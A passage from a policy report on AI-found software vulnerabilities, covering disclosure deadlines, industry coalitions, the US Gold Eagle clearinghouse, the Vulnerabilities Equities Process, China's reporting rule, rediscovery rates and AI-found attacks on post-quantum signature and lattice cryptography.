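Fixing the first flaw on day 30 instead of day 90 cuts the risk by more than half. Secrecy works well for the second flaw, because publishing it unfixed on day 30 would turn a risk of less than 1% into a certainty. The one-in-20 ratio is a guess, and finders tend to arrive in waves after a new model comes out, so the real figures could be much higher or lower.

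Anthropic announced the new deadlines in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). To justify them, the company says it is "seeing a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery", as quoted by ITPro, though without a figure. The claim is plausible, because in the company's test on published flaws, a generally available Claude model with its safeguards off found nearly as many as the restricted Mythos 5.2. A finder could use a similar test to set each deadline. If a cheap public model also finds the flaw, other people have probably found it already, and the maintainer should get less time.

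Anthropic instead sets its deadlines by severity. Project Zero declined to do this because severity doesn't change how likely attackers are to find a flaw. That is true, but attackers can do more harm with a severe flaw, which is a reason to fix it sooner. A weakness of Anthropic's policy is that it generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating over Anthropic's own, so an overworked maintainer can gain 15 days by calling a serious flaw moderate.

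A large vendor can meet a shorter deadline by moving paid engineers to security work. A volunteer project like the imaginary one can't, because in less than two weeks its backlog would be long enough to make new reports wait 30 days. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told ITPro that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Haste may also produce worse patches, and attackers can use a patch that fixes only part of a flaw, as one for PHP did in November, to find the rest. Longer deadlines don't solve the problem either. If the queue grows by 50 reports a month, a deadline of 180 days gives the project only about five more weeks before new reports start to miss it.

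### Fixes, limits and money

Changing the deadline can't by itself shorten the queue, so finders also offer to help with repairs. When Anthropic has the source code and its tools can produce a possible patch, it includes the patch with its report and offers to help the maintainer finish it. Stanley's message also mentions maintainers who use language models to write fixes. The maintainer still has to check that a patch removes the whole flaw and doesn't break anything that users depend on. That might take minutes for a small mistake in memory handling, but reviewing a change to how a program checks passwords may take nearly as long as writing it.

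Another proposal is to limit how many reports a finder may send. Anthropic already tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings, except for flaws that attackers are using. This protects the maintainer's time, but many findings then wait at Anthropic. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of these had then gone to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates of known flaws or had little effect in practice, but Anthropic writes that it is holding back many real ones because it lacks the capacity to report them. Attackers can still find those flaws, and maintainers who don't know about them can't fix them.

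A limit on each finder's reports also does little when there are many finders. If ten researchers who each send seven reports a month all accept a limit of five, the project still receives 50 a month. None of them knows what the others have sent, so the 50 could include many duplicates.

Finders can also pay maintainers. Curl's abandoned programme rewarded people for finding flaws, which models now do cheaply, but repairs depend on maintainers' time. Anthropic's $35 million fund from August would pay for 175 engineers for a year, if each costs $200,000. Split evenly among the 680 projects that have received the company's reports, that is about a quarter of an engineer each. This would help a small library a lot, but not a project like the Linux kernel. New staff also need months to learn a large program, and some volunteers have other jobs they don't want to leave. Sharing engineers between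 projects would help with both problems.

### One list for many finders

The Linux Foundation announced a shared team of this kind, Akrites, at the end of June. Its partners include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon Web Services and Cisco. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Akrites will set up a security team to help repair open-source packages and write a standard disclosure procedure. It is also meant to collect findings from many sources. If the large finders sent their reports to Akrites first, it could merge the duplicates before a maintainer saw them, as in the queue example. It can't merge reports from independent researchers who write straight to the maintainer, which was part of Torvalds' complaint.

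Other coalitions serve paying customers more directly. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell in May, and say it has $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. A customer with access to a model such as Mythos reports a flaw in the exact version of a package that the customer runs. Red Hat fixes that version and works with the original project to make the fix acceptable there too. This helps banks, which often run old versions that volunteers no longer support and that a patch to the newest version would not fix.

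Members of Athena, which is led by the software company Chainguard, pool the flaws they find. Chainguard patches them privately and gives members the repaired versions before the public hears of the flaws. In the meantime, members that run networks also block likely attacks. Chainguard's chief executive claimed in July that Athena had processed over 40,000 vulnerabilities, about eight times as many as Anthropic had reported to maintainers by November. That figure may include vulnerabilities that haven't been repaired, and he didn't say how many were duplicates.

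Early patches for members benefit the banks that pay for them and those banks' customers. But more than two dozen organisations may then hold a patch that the public lacks. If one copy leaks, an attacker can use a model to work out the flaw while everyone outside the coalition is still exposed. Athena could reduce this risk by setting a short deadline for releasing a patch to the public after members receive it.

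Infosecurity Magazine counts at least five such projects announced within about two months, and the US government launched its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July. If each keeps a separate list, a maintainer could receive six reports of the same flaw, which is the duplicate work these organisations were set up to prevent. They could check for duplicates by comparing hashes of their findings, without revealing the findings themselves. They would first have to agree on a standard way to describe the faulty line of code, because two reports that describe the same flaw in different words would have different hashes.

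OpenAI tried coordination on a smaller scale with PHP. PHP's maintainers led the repairs, while OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others prepared protections for websites before the flaws became public. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that OpenAI has since used the experience to write a five-stage plan, in which the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. This gives them more control than a fixed deadline does. But the coalition took about two months, twice as long as Anthropic will, from January, allow for a serious flaw.

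### What European law adds

All these arrangements are voluntary. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU, has imposed legal deadlines on manufacturers since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product, Article 14 requires it to report three times:

- an early warning within 24 hours;
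- a fuller notification within 72 hours, with general information about the flaw, the exploit and any measures users can take;
- a final report within 14 days after a fix or another protective measure becomes available.

The manufacturer must send the reports to a national cybersecurity response team and to the EU agency ENISA, and must also tell affected users. Severe incidents that affect a product's security have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the notification.

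The duty also applies to American companies that sell their products in Europe. But it starts only when there is reliable evidence that attackers have used the flaw, so it doesn't cover most of what models find. If Heron finds a flaw in a German company's database and nobody has exploited it, neither Heron's developer nor the German company has to report it under Article 14. The developer would have to report only exploited flaws in software that it sells itself, such as an app that customers install.

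The act does not cover volunteers who publish code without any commercial activity, and it imposes lighter duties and no fines on foundations that support open-source software for commercial use. This spares the people with the least time, but a company that builds a volunteer's library into its own product is still responsible for that product. If attackers exploit a flaw in the library, dozens of companies may each have to report it, and all of them may ask the same volunteer to fix it.

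## What does a government clearinghouse for flaws add?

Coalitions such as Akrites and Athena can merge duplicate reports from their own members, but neither sees everything the other receives. They also have little way of knowing which flaws foreign intelligence services are exploiting. In July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that accepts reports from anyone about flaws found with AI, ranks the flaws and helps get the important ones fixed.

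### A new front end for an old platform

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 required the treasury secretary to form the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* explains that AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily and that nobody has to report a flaw. According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, the order assigns Gold Eagle to find and confirm flaws, decide which repairs and patches come first, and coordinate searches so that people don't scan the same code twice.

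The White House (2026) announced the launch of Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline, and said it had already begun receiving reports. Gold Eagle would use "existing authorities and resources", so it gained no new legal powers and apparently no new money.

The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from CISA and the Pentagon, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Officials told reporters that engineers from government and industry would rank the flaws and help fix them, and that models such as Mythos would look for more flaws. CISA supplies the disclosure platform. The White House named the Pentagon as a partner but didn't give it a task of its own.

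On 14 August, CISA and the Treasury released the reporting tool. It takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates before they reach VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (Jamison (2026), *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). VINCE is a private online workspace where finders, software makers and CISA's analysts deal with a flaw together. Slides from the Idaho National Laboratory team that supports CISA's analysts show that the analysts were already using VINCE in May, before Trump signed the order (Bean (2026), *Insights into the CVD Process*), though some news reports in July described it as new. The new part is the software in front of VINCE, which handles AI reports in bulk. CISA tells people with ordinary reports to keep using VINCE directly, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

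### One report's path

Suppose Heron's developer reports the flaw in the image library to Gold Eagle, and two independent researchers report the same flaw that week. One describes a crash when the library opens a damaged photo, and the other identifies the faulty line of code.

Gold Eagle's software has to recognise that all three reports describe the same flaw. Analysts following Bean's slides look for an existing CVE record and search old cases and publications. Those checks catch flaws that are already known, but only someone who holds all three new reports can tell that they describe one unpublished flaw. A missed duplicate wastes an hour of somebody's time, but wrongly merging two different flaws is more serious because the maintainer may fix one and never hear about the other.

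Next, someone confirms that the flaw is real and that an attacker could reach it. Engineers then rank it by asking, for example, whether hospitals or power companies use the library and whether attackers have already found the flaw. If the report meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure, a case opens in VINCE.

An analyst brings the finders and the maintainer into the case, and can add companies that have copied the library into their own products. Everyone involved can then agree on a patch and a date in one place instead of through dozens of private emails. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, which predates Gold Eagle, aims for the agency, the software maker and the finder to publish at the same time.

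The maintainer can still refuse to fix the flaw. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't direct companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). CISA applies pressure mainly by publishing flaws. Its disclosure policy has long allowed it to publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact an unresponsive software maker, even if no patch exists, but publishing an unpatched flaw also puts users at risk.

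Like Akrites, Gold Eagle can't merge reports that go straight to the maintainer. If Gold Eagle received half of the 70 monthly reports in the queue example and 70% of those were duplicates, the project would still get about 45 reports a month, more than twice what it can handle.

### Capacity and results

MeriTalk reports that Jay Gazlay, then acting head of vulnerability management at CISA, said on 28 October that Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases. An AI system would sort the submissions first. Neither the White House's launch announcement nor MeriTalk's account of the speech gives the number of cases handled so far, the number of participants or the time it takes to get a flaw fixed.

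The government didn't name the participating companies at the launch either, although Anthropic had said it would take part, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Anthropic's dashboard shows that an organisation can publish counts of reports and patches without revealing any unfixed flaw. For Gold Eagle, the most useful figure would be the median time from report to patch, compared with that for similar flaws that finders reported directly. The comparison would have to allow for difficulty, because Gold Eagle may get more of the flaws that affect many products and take longest to repair.

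### CVE records and patching deadlines

Once the library's flaw becomes public, it needs a CVE record. The non-profit MITRE runs the CVE programme with CISA funding, and several hundred software makers and other bodies assign CVE numbers. The programme had reportedly published over 67,000 records by mid-September 2026. That already exceeded the full-year forecast from FIRST, an international association of security teams, whose middle estimate was about 59,000. VulnCheck's figure of 100,000 by November would mean the daily rate roughly doubled in the autumn, so VulnCheck may be counting something slightly different.

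With so many records, small omissions waste a lot of time. If a record doesn't list the affected versions and 10,000 organisations each spend ten minutes finding them, together they spend almost 1,700 hours on something one analyst could have done for all of them in an afternoon. In September 2025 CISA said the CVE programme should move from an era of growth to one of quality, which includes more complete records. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology now adds context to only some of the CVE records in its public database, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Gold Eagle could help by completing records before publication, while the finder and the maintainer are still in the same VINCE case.

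CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04 then tells federal agencies how quickly to patch. CISA issued it days after the executive order, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The directive appears to be the source of the 3-, 14- and 60-day deadlines that Forkast describes. Agencies set priorities by how easily attackers could exploit a flaw and how much risk it creates, so they might have to patch a moderate flaw on a public website sooner than a severe one on an isolated machine.

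Under the directive, if Gold Eagle's engineers show that attackers are exploiting the library on public websites, CISA can set a deadline for every civilian agency to fix it, but not for the library's maintainer, a hospital or a bank. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests that bank regulators may eventually refer to Gold Eagle in their guidance, which would make the clearinghouse harder for banks to ignore.

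### Which flaws can people ignore?

"Most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored," Gazlay said in the same speech, advising agencies with limited staff to concentrate on internet-facing systems and on flaws known to have been exploited.

Past data suggest that attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws. VulnCheck counted 768 flaws first publicly reported as exploited in 2024, equal to about 2% of the roughly 40,000 new CVE records that year. Even if attackers secretly used several times as many, most flaws would have caused no known harm.

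But Gazlay also gave an example that weakens his advice. His team had used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only interrupt a service, into one that let an attacker run commands on the machine. If models make this easy, a flaw that was safe to ignore may become dangerous within a month. The 2% figure also predates cheap AI agents that can search obscure systems, so the share may rise.

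His claim is also about users, and doesn't easily apply to maintainers. A federal agency can ignore a flaw in a feature it has switched off, but the maintainer has to consider everyone who has left it on.

For Gold Eagle, the claim means that sorting matters more than collecting. Sorting is difficult when few cases are urgent, because even a small rate of false alarms produces a large number of them. If a share *b* of cases is urgent, and the AI system flags a share *s* of the urgent cases and a share *f* of the others, the share of flagged cases that are really urgent is

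$$\frac{sb}{sb+f(1-b)}$$

The table uses a hypothetical example of 300,000 cases a year, of which 2% are urgent, and a system that flags 95% of the urgent ones. It assumes that a person spends eight hours on each flagged case and works 1,800 hours a year.

| False alarms among the other cases | Flagged cases | Share really urgent | People needed | Urgent cases missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 20,400 | 28% | 91 | 300 |
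| 1% | 8,640 | 66% | 38 | 300 |

Checking every case by hand would take over 1,300 people, so Gold Eagle can't work at this scale without automated sorting. The 300 missed cases are a reason to keep the rejected reports and check them again when a better model arrives or attackers change their methods.

Some of the ranking can't happen centrally. Engineers at Gold Eagle can show that a flaw in the image library is exploitable, but they don't know whether a particular hospital runs the library on a public server. Gazlay urged agencies to keep full inventories of their systems and to ask suppliers for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. An organisation without either may not know that a warning about the library applies to it.

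### Legal protection for sharing

A company that reports a flaw takes some legal risk. Suppose a bank finds a flaw in software it rents and reports it to Gold Eagle. The software's maker might sue the bank for breaking a confidentiality clause. If the bank and its competitors agree on who will scan which products, that might raise antitrust questions. Someone could also request the report from the government under public-records law.

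The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses all three risks. It protects companies from liability and antitrust law when they share threat information with the government or each other, and exempts what they give the government from disclosure. Its definition of threat information includes security vulnerabilities, so the act can cover flaws that nobody has exploited. However, electronic reports to the government generally get the liability protection only if they go through a process run by the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. A company that reports a flaw through CISA's tool therefore has a better claim to protection than one that emails a Treasury official.

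The protection also covers only lawsuits over the sharing itself, so a customer could still sue a software maker because its product was unsafe. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, wants stronger protection for companies that report their own problems, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. He cited SolarWinds, a software company whose products Russian hackers used to enter government networks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company and its security chief in 2023, then dropped the case in 2025. The 2015 act would probably not have prevented that lawsuit, because the suit was over what they had told investors.

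Congress has let the act lapse twice, for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and for three days around the start of February 2026. In September, a stopgap funding bill extended it to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). In early December, Congress still had no agreement on spending (Defense Daily, *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*). The White House had submitted its requests for another stopgap, which could extend the act again.

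Some members of both parties support a longer extension. Section 1706 of the House's defence bill would renew the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the act, has refused to allow a long renewal unless it also bars officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech, an issue unrelated to software flaws.

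If the act lapsed again, it would not protect information shared after that. A report that the bank sent on 10 December would stay protected, but further details about the same flaw sent on 12 December might not. A senior White House official told reporters in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the act. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share intelligence about attacks, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He added that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting.

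These views are compatible. Daniel's members already have contracts with each other and years of practice, while Gold Eagle needs companies that have never reported an unfixed flaw to the government. The earlier lapses are weak evidence of how those companies would react, because both came before Gold Eagle existed. Wiley suggests that the terms for joining could supply some of the missing protection. The terms could stop participants from suing each other, but couldn't bind outsiders or change antitrust law.

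### Does the government have to run it?

In August, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. The White House had promised repairs at a speed and scale "never seen before". Software can rank flaws faster, but maintainers still have to write the patches.

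CISA's staff shortage makes the larger promises less plausible. The agency lost about a third of its workforce in 2025, and Daniel says it has been issuing fewer alerts because of lower "staffing and dollars". Even in the table's optimistic case, checking alone would take 38 skilled people. Companies could lend engineers, but those from security firms would then see flaws in competitors' products.

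SC Media reported that, at the launch, the administration had also not specified which agency would oversee daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. The Treasury has close links with banks, while CISA has the platform and more experience of disclosure. This division could work well as long as the two agree, but a water company whose flaw ranked below a bank's would want to know which agency to ask for a review.

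A thief who copied Gold Eagle's files would get a ready-made list of ways into American systems. The size of that list depends on how quickly maintainers fix the flaws. If confirmed flaws arrive at a rate of *λ* a month and each stays unfixed for an average of *W* months, the store settles at

$$L=\lambda W$$

If Gold Eagle received 500 new flaws a month and each took three months to fix, it would hold 1,500 unfixed flaws at any time. Cutting the average to one month would reduce that number to 500. Officials could reduce the danger of a leak further by deleting working exploits once engineers had confirmed the flaws. The Record reports that in July officials were still building a system to distribute flaws without leaks. Theft is a realistic worry, since hackers whom the Treasury linked to the Chinese state broke into some of the department's workstations in late 2024. Software makers may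 also hesitate to take part because the NSA, which the order gives a consulting role, has an interest in keeping some flaws for itself.

The best argument for a central body is that sometimes only someone who sees every list can spot duplicate findings. If 12 organisations each compared findings with all the others, they would need 66 separate arrangements, but with one clearinghouse they would need only 12. A private body such as Akrites could also do this, and some companies might trust it more than a government one.

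Private companies would find it harder to rank flaws across sectors. A bank's security team knows how much the bank depends on the image library but not whether a water company does. CISA works with both, and intelligence agencies may know that a foreign service is exploiting the library. When attackers exploited a flaw in the logging tool Log4j in 2021, CISA and the private sector spent months finding the products that contained the tool, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Many suppliers had not recorded that they used it. A clearinghouse could start such a search before a flaw became public, although each additional company it asked would increase the risk of a leak.

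Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, expects the greatest benefit for local governments and other small operators that can't study new flaws themselves. With a ranked list, a technician at a rural hospital wouldn't have to read thousands of records, but would still have to install the patches. Gold Eagle could therefore use the merged findings of Akrites and Athena instead of competing with them for reports, and have its engineers work on the ranking that those groups can't do.

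## Can developers trust a government with flaws that have no fix?

A developer that reports a flaw to Gold Eagle wants someone to fix it. The NSA, which has a consulting role there, might prefer the flaw to stay open for a while. An unfixed flaw in a foreign ministry's router may let the agency read the ministry's mail, but an American hospital may own the same model of router. An agency that both defends networks and breaks into them faces this conflict whenever it learns of a zero-day.

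The NSA's secrecy about a flaw in Windows contributed to a worldwide cyberattack in 2017. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used EternalBlue, an exploit for the flaw, for more than five years. It warned Microsoft only after the exploit was stolen. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, the exploit appeared online in April, and in May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Secrecy was only part of the cause, because the hospitals had two months to install the patch.

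The NSA's experiments with Mythos, on American military networks and foreign ones, could serve both defence and spying. The foreign networks belong to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to a New York Times report cited by Defense One. The agency was testing what Mythos can do, and the report doesn't say the NSA has broken into anything with it. But foreign networks run many of the same products as American ones, so a flaw the NSA finds abroad will often exist at home too.

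### Who decides whether to keep a flaw

The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means agencies' interests in a flaw. The White House published the charter in November 2017 as *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. An agency that learns of a flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five more business days to claim an interest and accept or dispute the first agency's proposal. A board that meets monthly settles disagreements by consensus or, failing that, by a vote. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.

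Ten bodies sit on the board: the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and OMB. They consider how widely people use the product, how easily an attacker could find and exploit the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. They weigh this against how useful the flaw is to spies, the police or the military, and whether those agencies could get the same information another way. They also consider how companies and allies would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw.

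The charter favours disclosure, which it calls "clearly in the national interest" in most cases. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider that decision every year. It can also choose a middle course, such as telling people how to protect themselves without describing the flaw.

Agencies need not submit a flaw if an agreement with a foreign or private partner restricts what they may disclose, or if the flaw belongs to certain sensitive operations. A classified annex describes these exemptions, and most board members learn only how many flaws each agency has held back. The process also excludes badly configured devices, and flaws from security research or incident response that officials intend to disclose quickly.

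Outsiders can see very little of how this process works. The first public figures cover 2023, when the government disclosed 39 flaws. Ten of them had been through the process in an earlier year, so officials had presumably withheld those for a time. The figures don't include the number of flaws the government still holds, so outsiders can't calculate what share it discloses. A president can also change the charter, because it is only a policy. A 2017 bill, the PATCH Act, would have put the process into law, but Congress did not pass it.

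### Does the process cover what models find?

Suppose Heron finds a flaw in a router, and its developer reports the flaw through CISA. Because everyone intends to disclose it quickly, the exemption for security research should apply, and the report should go to the router's maker without a debate about keeping the flaw secret. But the exemption doesn't stop an intelligence agency that sees the report from using the flaw until customers have installed the patch. With a 90-day deadline and the median of 43 days to patch, the agency could have more than four months to use it.

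If the developer instead reports a flaw in its own product, the process probably doesn't apply, because the charter treats a flaw as publicly known once the product's maker is aware of it. This makes sense for a process that decides whether to tell the maker, but it leaves open what else the government may do with the information.

The last case is a flaw that the NSA finds by running a borrowed copy of Heron. The government has discovered the flaw itself, so the agency should submit it. But if the loan agreement has strict confidentiality terms, officials could argue that the exemption for partner agreements applies. A developer that wants these flaws fixed should therefore make sure the agreement explicitly allows officials to report any flaw they find with Heron to the maker of the affected software.

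The process is also too slow for a model that finds flaws in bulk. The board normally meets once a month. If Heron found 1,000 flaws in a month and the board spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work. The board could instead decide on whole categories of flaws, for example by disclosing every flaw in widely used open-source software and reviewing only the exceptions. That would suit the charter's preference for disclosure and leave time for the difficult cases.

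### China's 48-hour rule

China gives companies less choice. Since 1 September 2021, the makers of network products sold there have had to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The rules encourage independent researchers to report flaws but don't require them to. They also forbid anyone to share information about unpublished flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. If a Chinese AI developer's model found a flaw in Windows, the developer could tell Microsoft but not CISA.

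In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the reports with other bodies, including some connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Intelligence officers can therefore learn of a flaw while the maker is still working on a patch.

Chinese researchers face pressure to report flaws to the government even when the disclosure rules don't require it. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found the Log4j flaw in November 2021 and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government. The suspension gave other Chinese researchers good reason to report their findings to the government quickly.

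There is less evidence that the rule has led to more attacks. Microsoft wrote in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that the rule had probably contributed to Chinese groups' increased use of zero-days. Google counted 7 zero-days used by Chinese state groups in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 5 in 2024, which shows no clear trend. These counts include only attacks that someone detected and attributed, and a state that gets early reports could also use them in ways that nobody notices. The rule clearly gives Chinese intelligence agencies an opportunity, but public data isn't enough to establish how often they use it.

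An American developer can choose whether to report a flaw, and the US process at least starts from a preference for disclosure. But in both countries, once the government knows about a flaw, the developer must rely on officials it can't observe. The European rule gives officials less temptation, because it requires early reports only of flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

### Will someone else find it first?

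Keeping a flaw secret makes the most sense if nobody else is likely to find it. Two studies from 2017 measured how often others find the same flaw, with quite different results.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private collection of about 200 zero-day exploits. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before they became public. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of them. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used over 4,000 publicly reported flaws, mostly in browsers and phones, to estimate that 15% to 20% of flaws were found independently at least twice within a year.

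The two estimates differ partly because the studies could observe different people. Ablon and Bogart's exploits came from skilled people who wanted flaws that would last, and the researchers couldn't detect a rival who found one and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues studied products that many people search for flaws to earn rewards, which makes it more likely that two people find the same one. An intelligence agency's collection is probably more like Ablon and Bogart's, but their 5.7% underestimates how often anyone else finds the same flaw.

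Both studies also predate models that can search code cheaply. If *q* is the old yearly chance of rediscovery and AI makes people search *k* times as effectively, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within *t* years is

$$1-(1-q)^{kt}$$

The table uses 17.5% for the second study, the middle of its range, and a fivefold speed-up as a purely hypothetical example.

| Yearly rate before AI | Speed-up | Found by others within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
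|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5.7% | None | 6% | 16% | 25% |
| 5.7% | 5 times | 25% | 59% | 77% |
| 17.5% | None | 18% | 44% | 62% |
| 17.5% | 5 times | 62% | 94% | 99% |

At the higher rediscovery rates, a stockpile loses value in two ways. If an honest person finds the flaw, the maker patches it and the agency loses its tool. If a criminal or a foreign service finds it, Americans are exposed to a danger their own government knew about. Assuming every rediscovery were hostile, a year of secret use would be worthwhile at the lowest rate in the table if the intelligence were worth more than about a seventeenth of the harm from a rediscovery, and at the highest rate if it were worth more than about three-fifths.

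No one has measured the speed-up well yet, but there are signs of one. Anthropic has reported more rediscovery without giving a number, and models from different companies have found flaws in the same targets within weeks of each other. However, agencies prize flaws in obscure foreign products or in products that require rare hardware to test, and cheap public searches may take years to find them.

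Schneier raised another objection in 2014, when he asked whether flaws were sparse or plentiful. If a program has only a few, each repair makes it noticeably safer. If it has thousands, an attacker who loses one can use another, so disclosure achieves little. Models that find flaws by the thousand seem to suggest that flaws are plentiful, but disclosure still helps if attackers and defenders find the same ones, and they probably will if they run similar models over the same code. Disclosure also carries a risk, because attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw and a rural hospital may take months to install it. That risk is a reason to prepare the repair carefully before publishing, but a much weaker reason to withhold the flaw from the maker.

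### An attack on the mathematics

The flaws discussed so far have been mistakes in programs. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on the mathematical design of HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. NIST was considering HAWK as a standard for post-quantum cryptography, meaning methods that should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, but nobody is publicly known to have built one.

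Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that made the search for a secret key much shorter. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), a security consultant's analysis, the attack recovered working keys for two test examples of HAWK-256, a small version, in a few hours on one server. For the larger HAWK-512, it cut the estimated work from 2¹⁵⁰ basic steps to at most 2¹⁰⁸, which would take about ten million years at a billion billion steps a second. An estimate more favourable to the attacker, based on a method in HAWK's own specification, is about 2⁸¹ steps, but the researchers didn't attempt the attack on HAWK-512.

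Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and the designers helped verify it before it became public on 28 July. No company relied on HAWK yet, so nobody had to replace it urgently. The designers could roughly double the key size, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal, or change the underlying mathematics.

A paper dated 17 July described another attack on HAWK, and its author later attributed the work to GPT-5.6. That attack was weaker and used a different method, so it was not a rediscovery of Anthropic's flaw. Secrecy therefore protects cryptography less than the 2017 figures suggest, because a rival can break a design without finding the same weakness. HAWK was an unusually popular target, though. NIST had publicly asked researchers to examine that part of its mathematics more closely.

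In an older case, by contrast, IBM's designers knew in 1974 about a powerful technique for attacking ciphers and strengthened the American encryption standard DES against it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept the technique secret, and academics published it only around 1990. Governments and developers can't count on a similar secret lasting sixteen years now that any well-funded team can use AI models.

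### Two warnings in one day

Rumours of a bigger discovery spread in late November 2026. According to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, a newsletter, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on 25 November that AI companies were almost certainly sitting on cryptographic "bombshells". Four days later Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on an Anthropic paper, posted a hash of its title. Someone worked out the title by the next morning. (A plain hash hides a short text poorly, because people can hash their guesses until one matches.)

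Anthropic published that paper and three others on 30 November. They concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on them. The main result is a quantum algorithm that would beat earlier attacks on some of the underlying problems, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. At the key sizes in use, it is far slower than existing methods. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new group of more than 20 outside cryptographers, recommended continuing the move to the new standards.

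Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that two days later, on 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

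Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the advice that night. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote, "Yes, it's a big deal," but added that he couldn't give all the details yet. Reuters could not reconcile the official statements, according to The National's *US tech companies call for adoption of advanced encryption* (2026).

The two statements can both be true. A threat can be significant for secrets that must last decades without putting anyone's bank account at risk this month. Denying an "immediate and widespread" threat also doesn't rule out an attack that only a few states could carry out against selected targets, since such an attack would not be widespread. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's NCSC came close to describing such a threat on 3 December. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from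 Anthropic research*, quotes him saying that the discovery was new and valid, and that exploiting it would remain "the domain of national security". He also said there was no immediate threat.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and have no connection with the lattice papers. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe the statement as an attempt to calm the public after a week of confusing warnings.

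### What outsiders can infer

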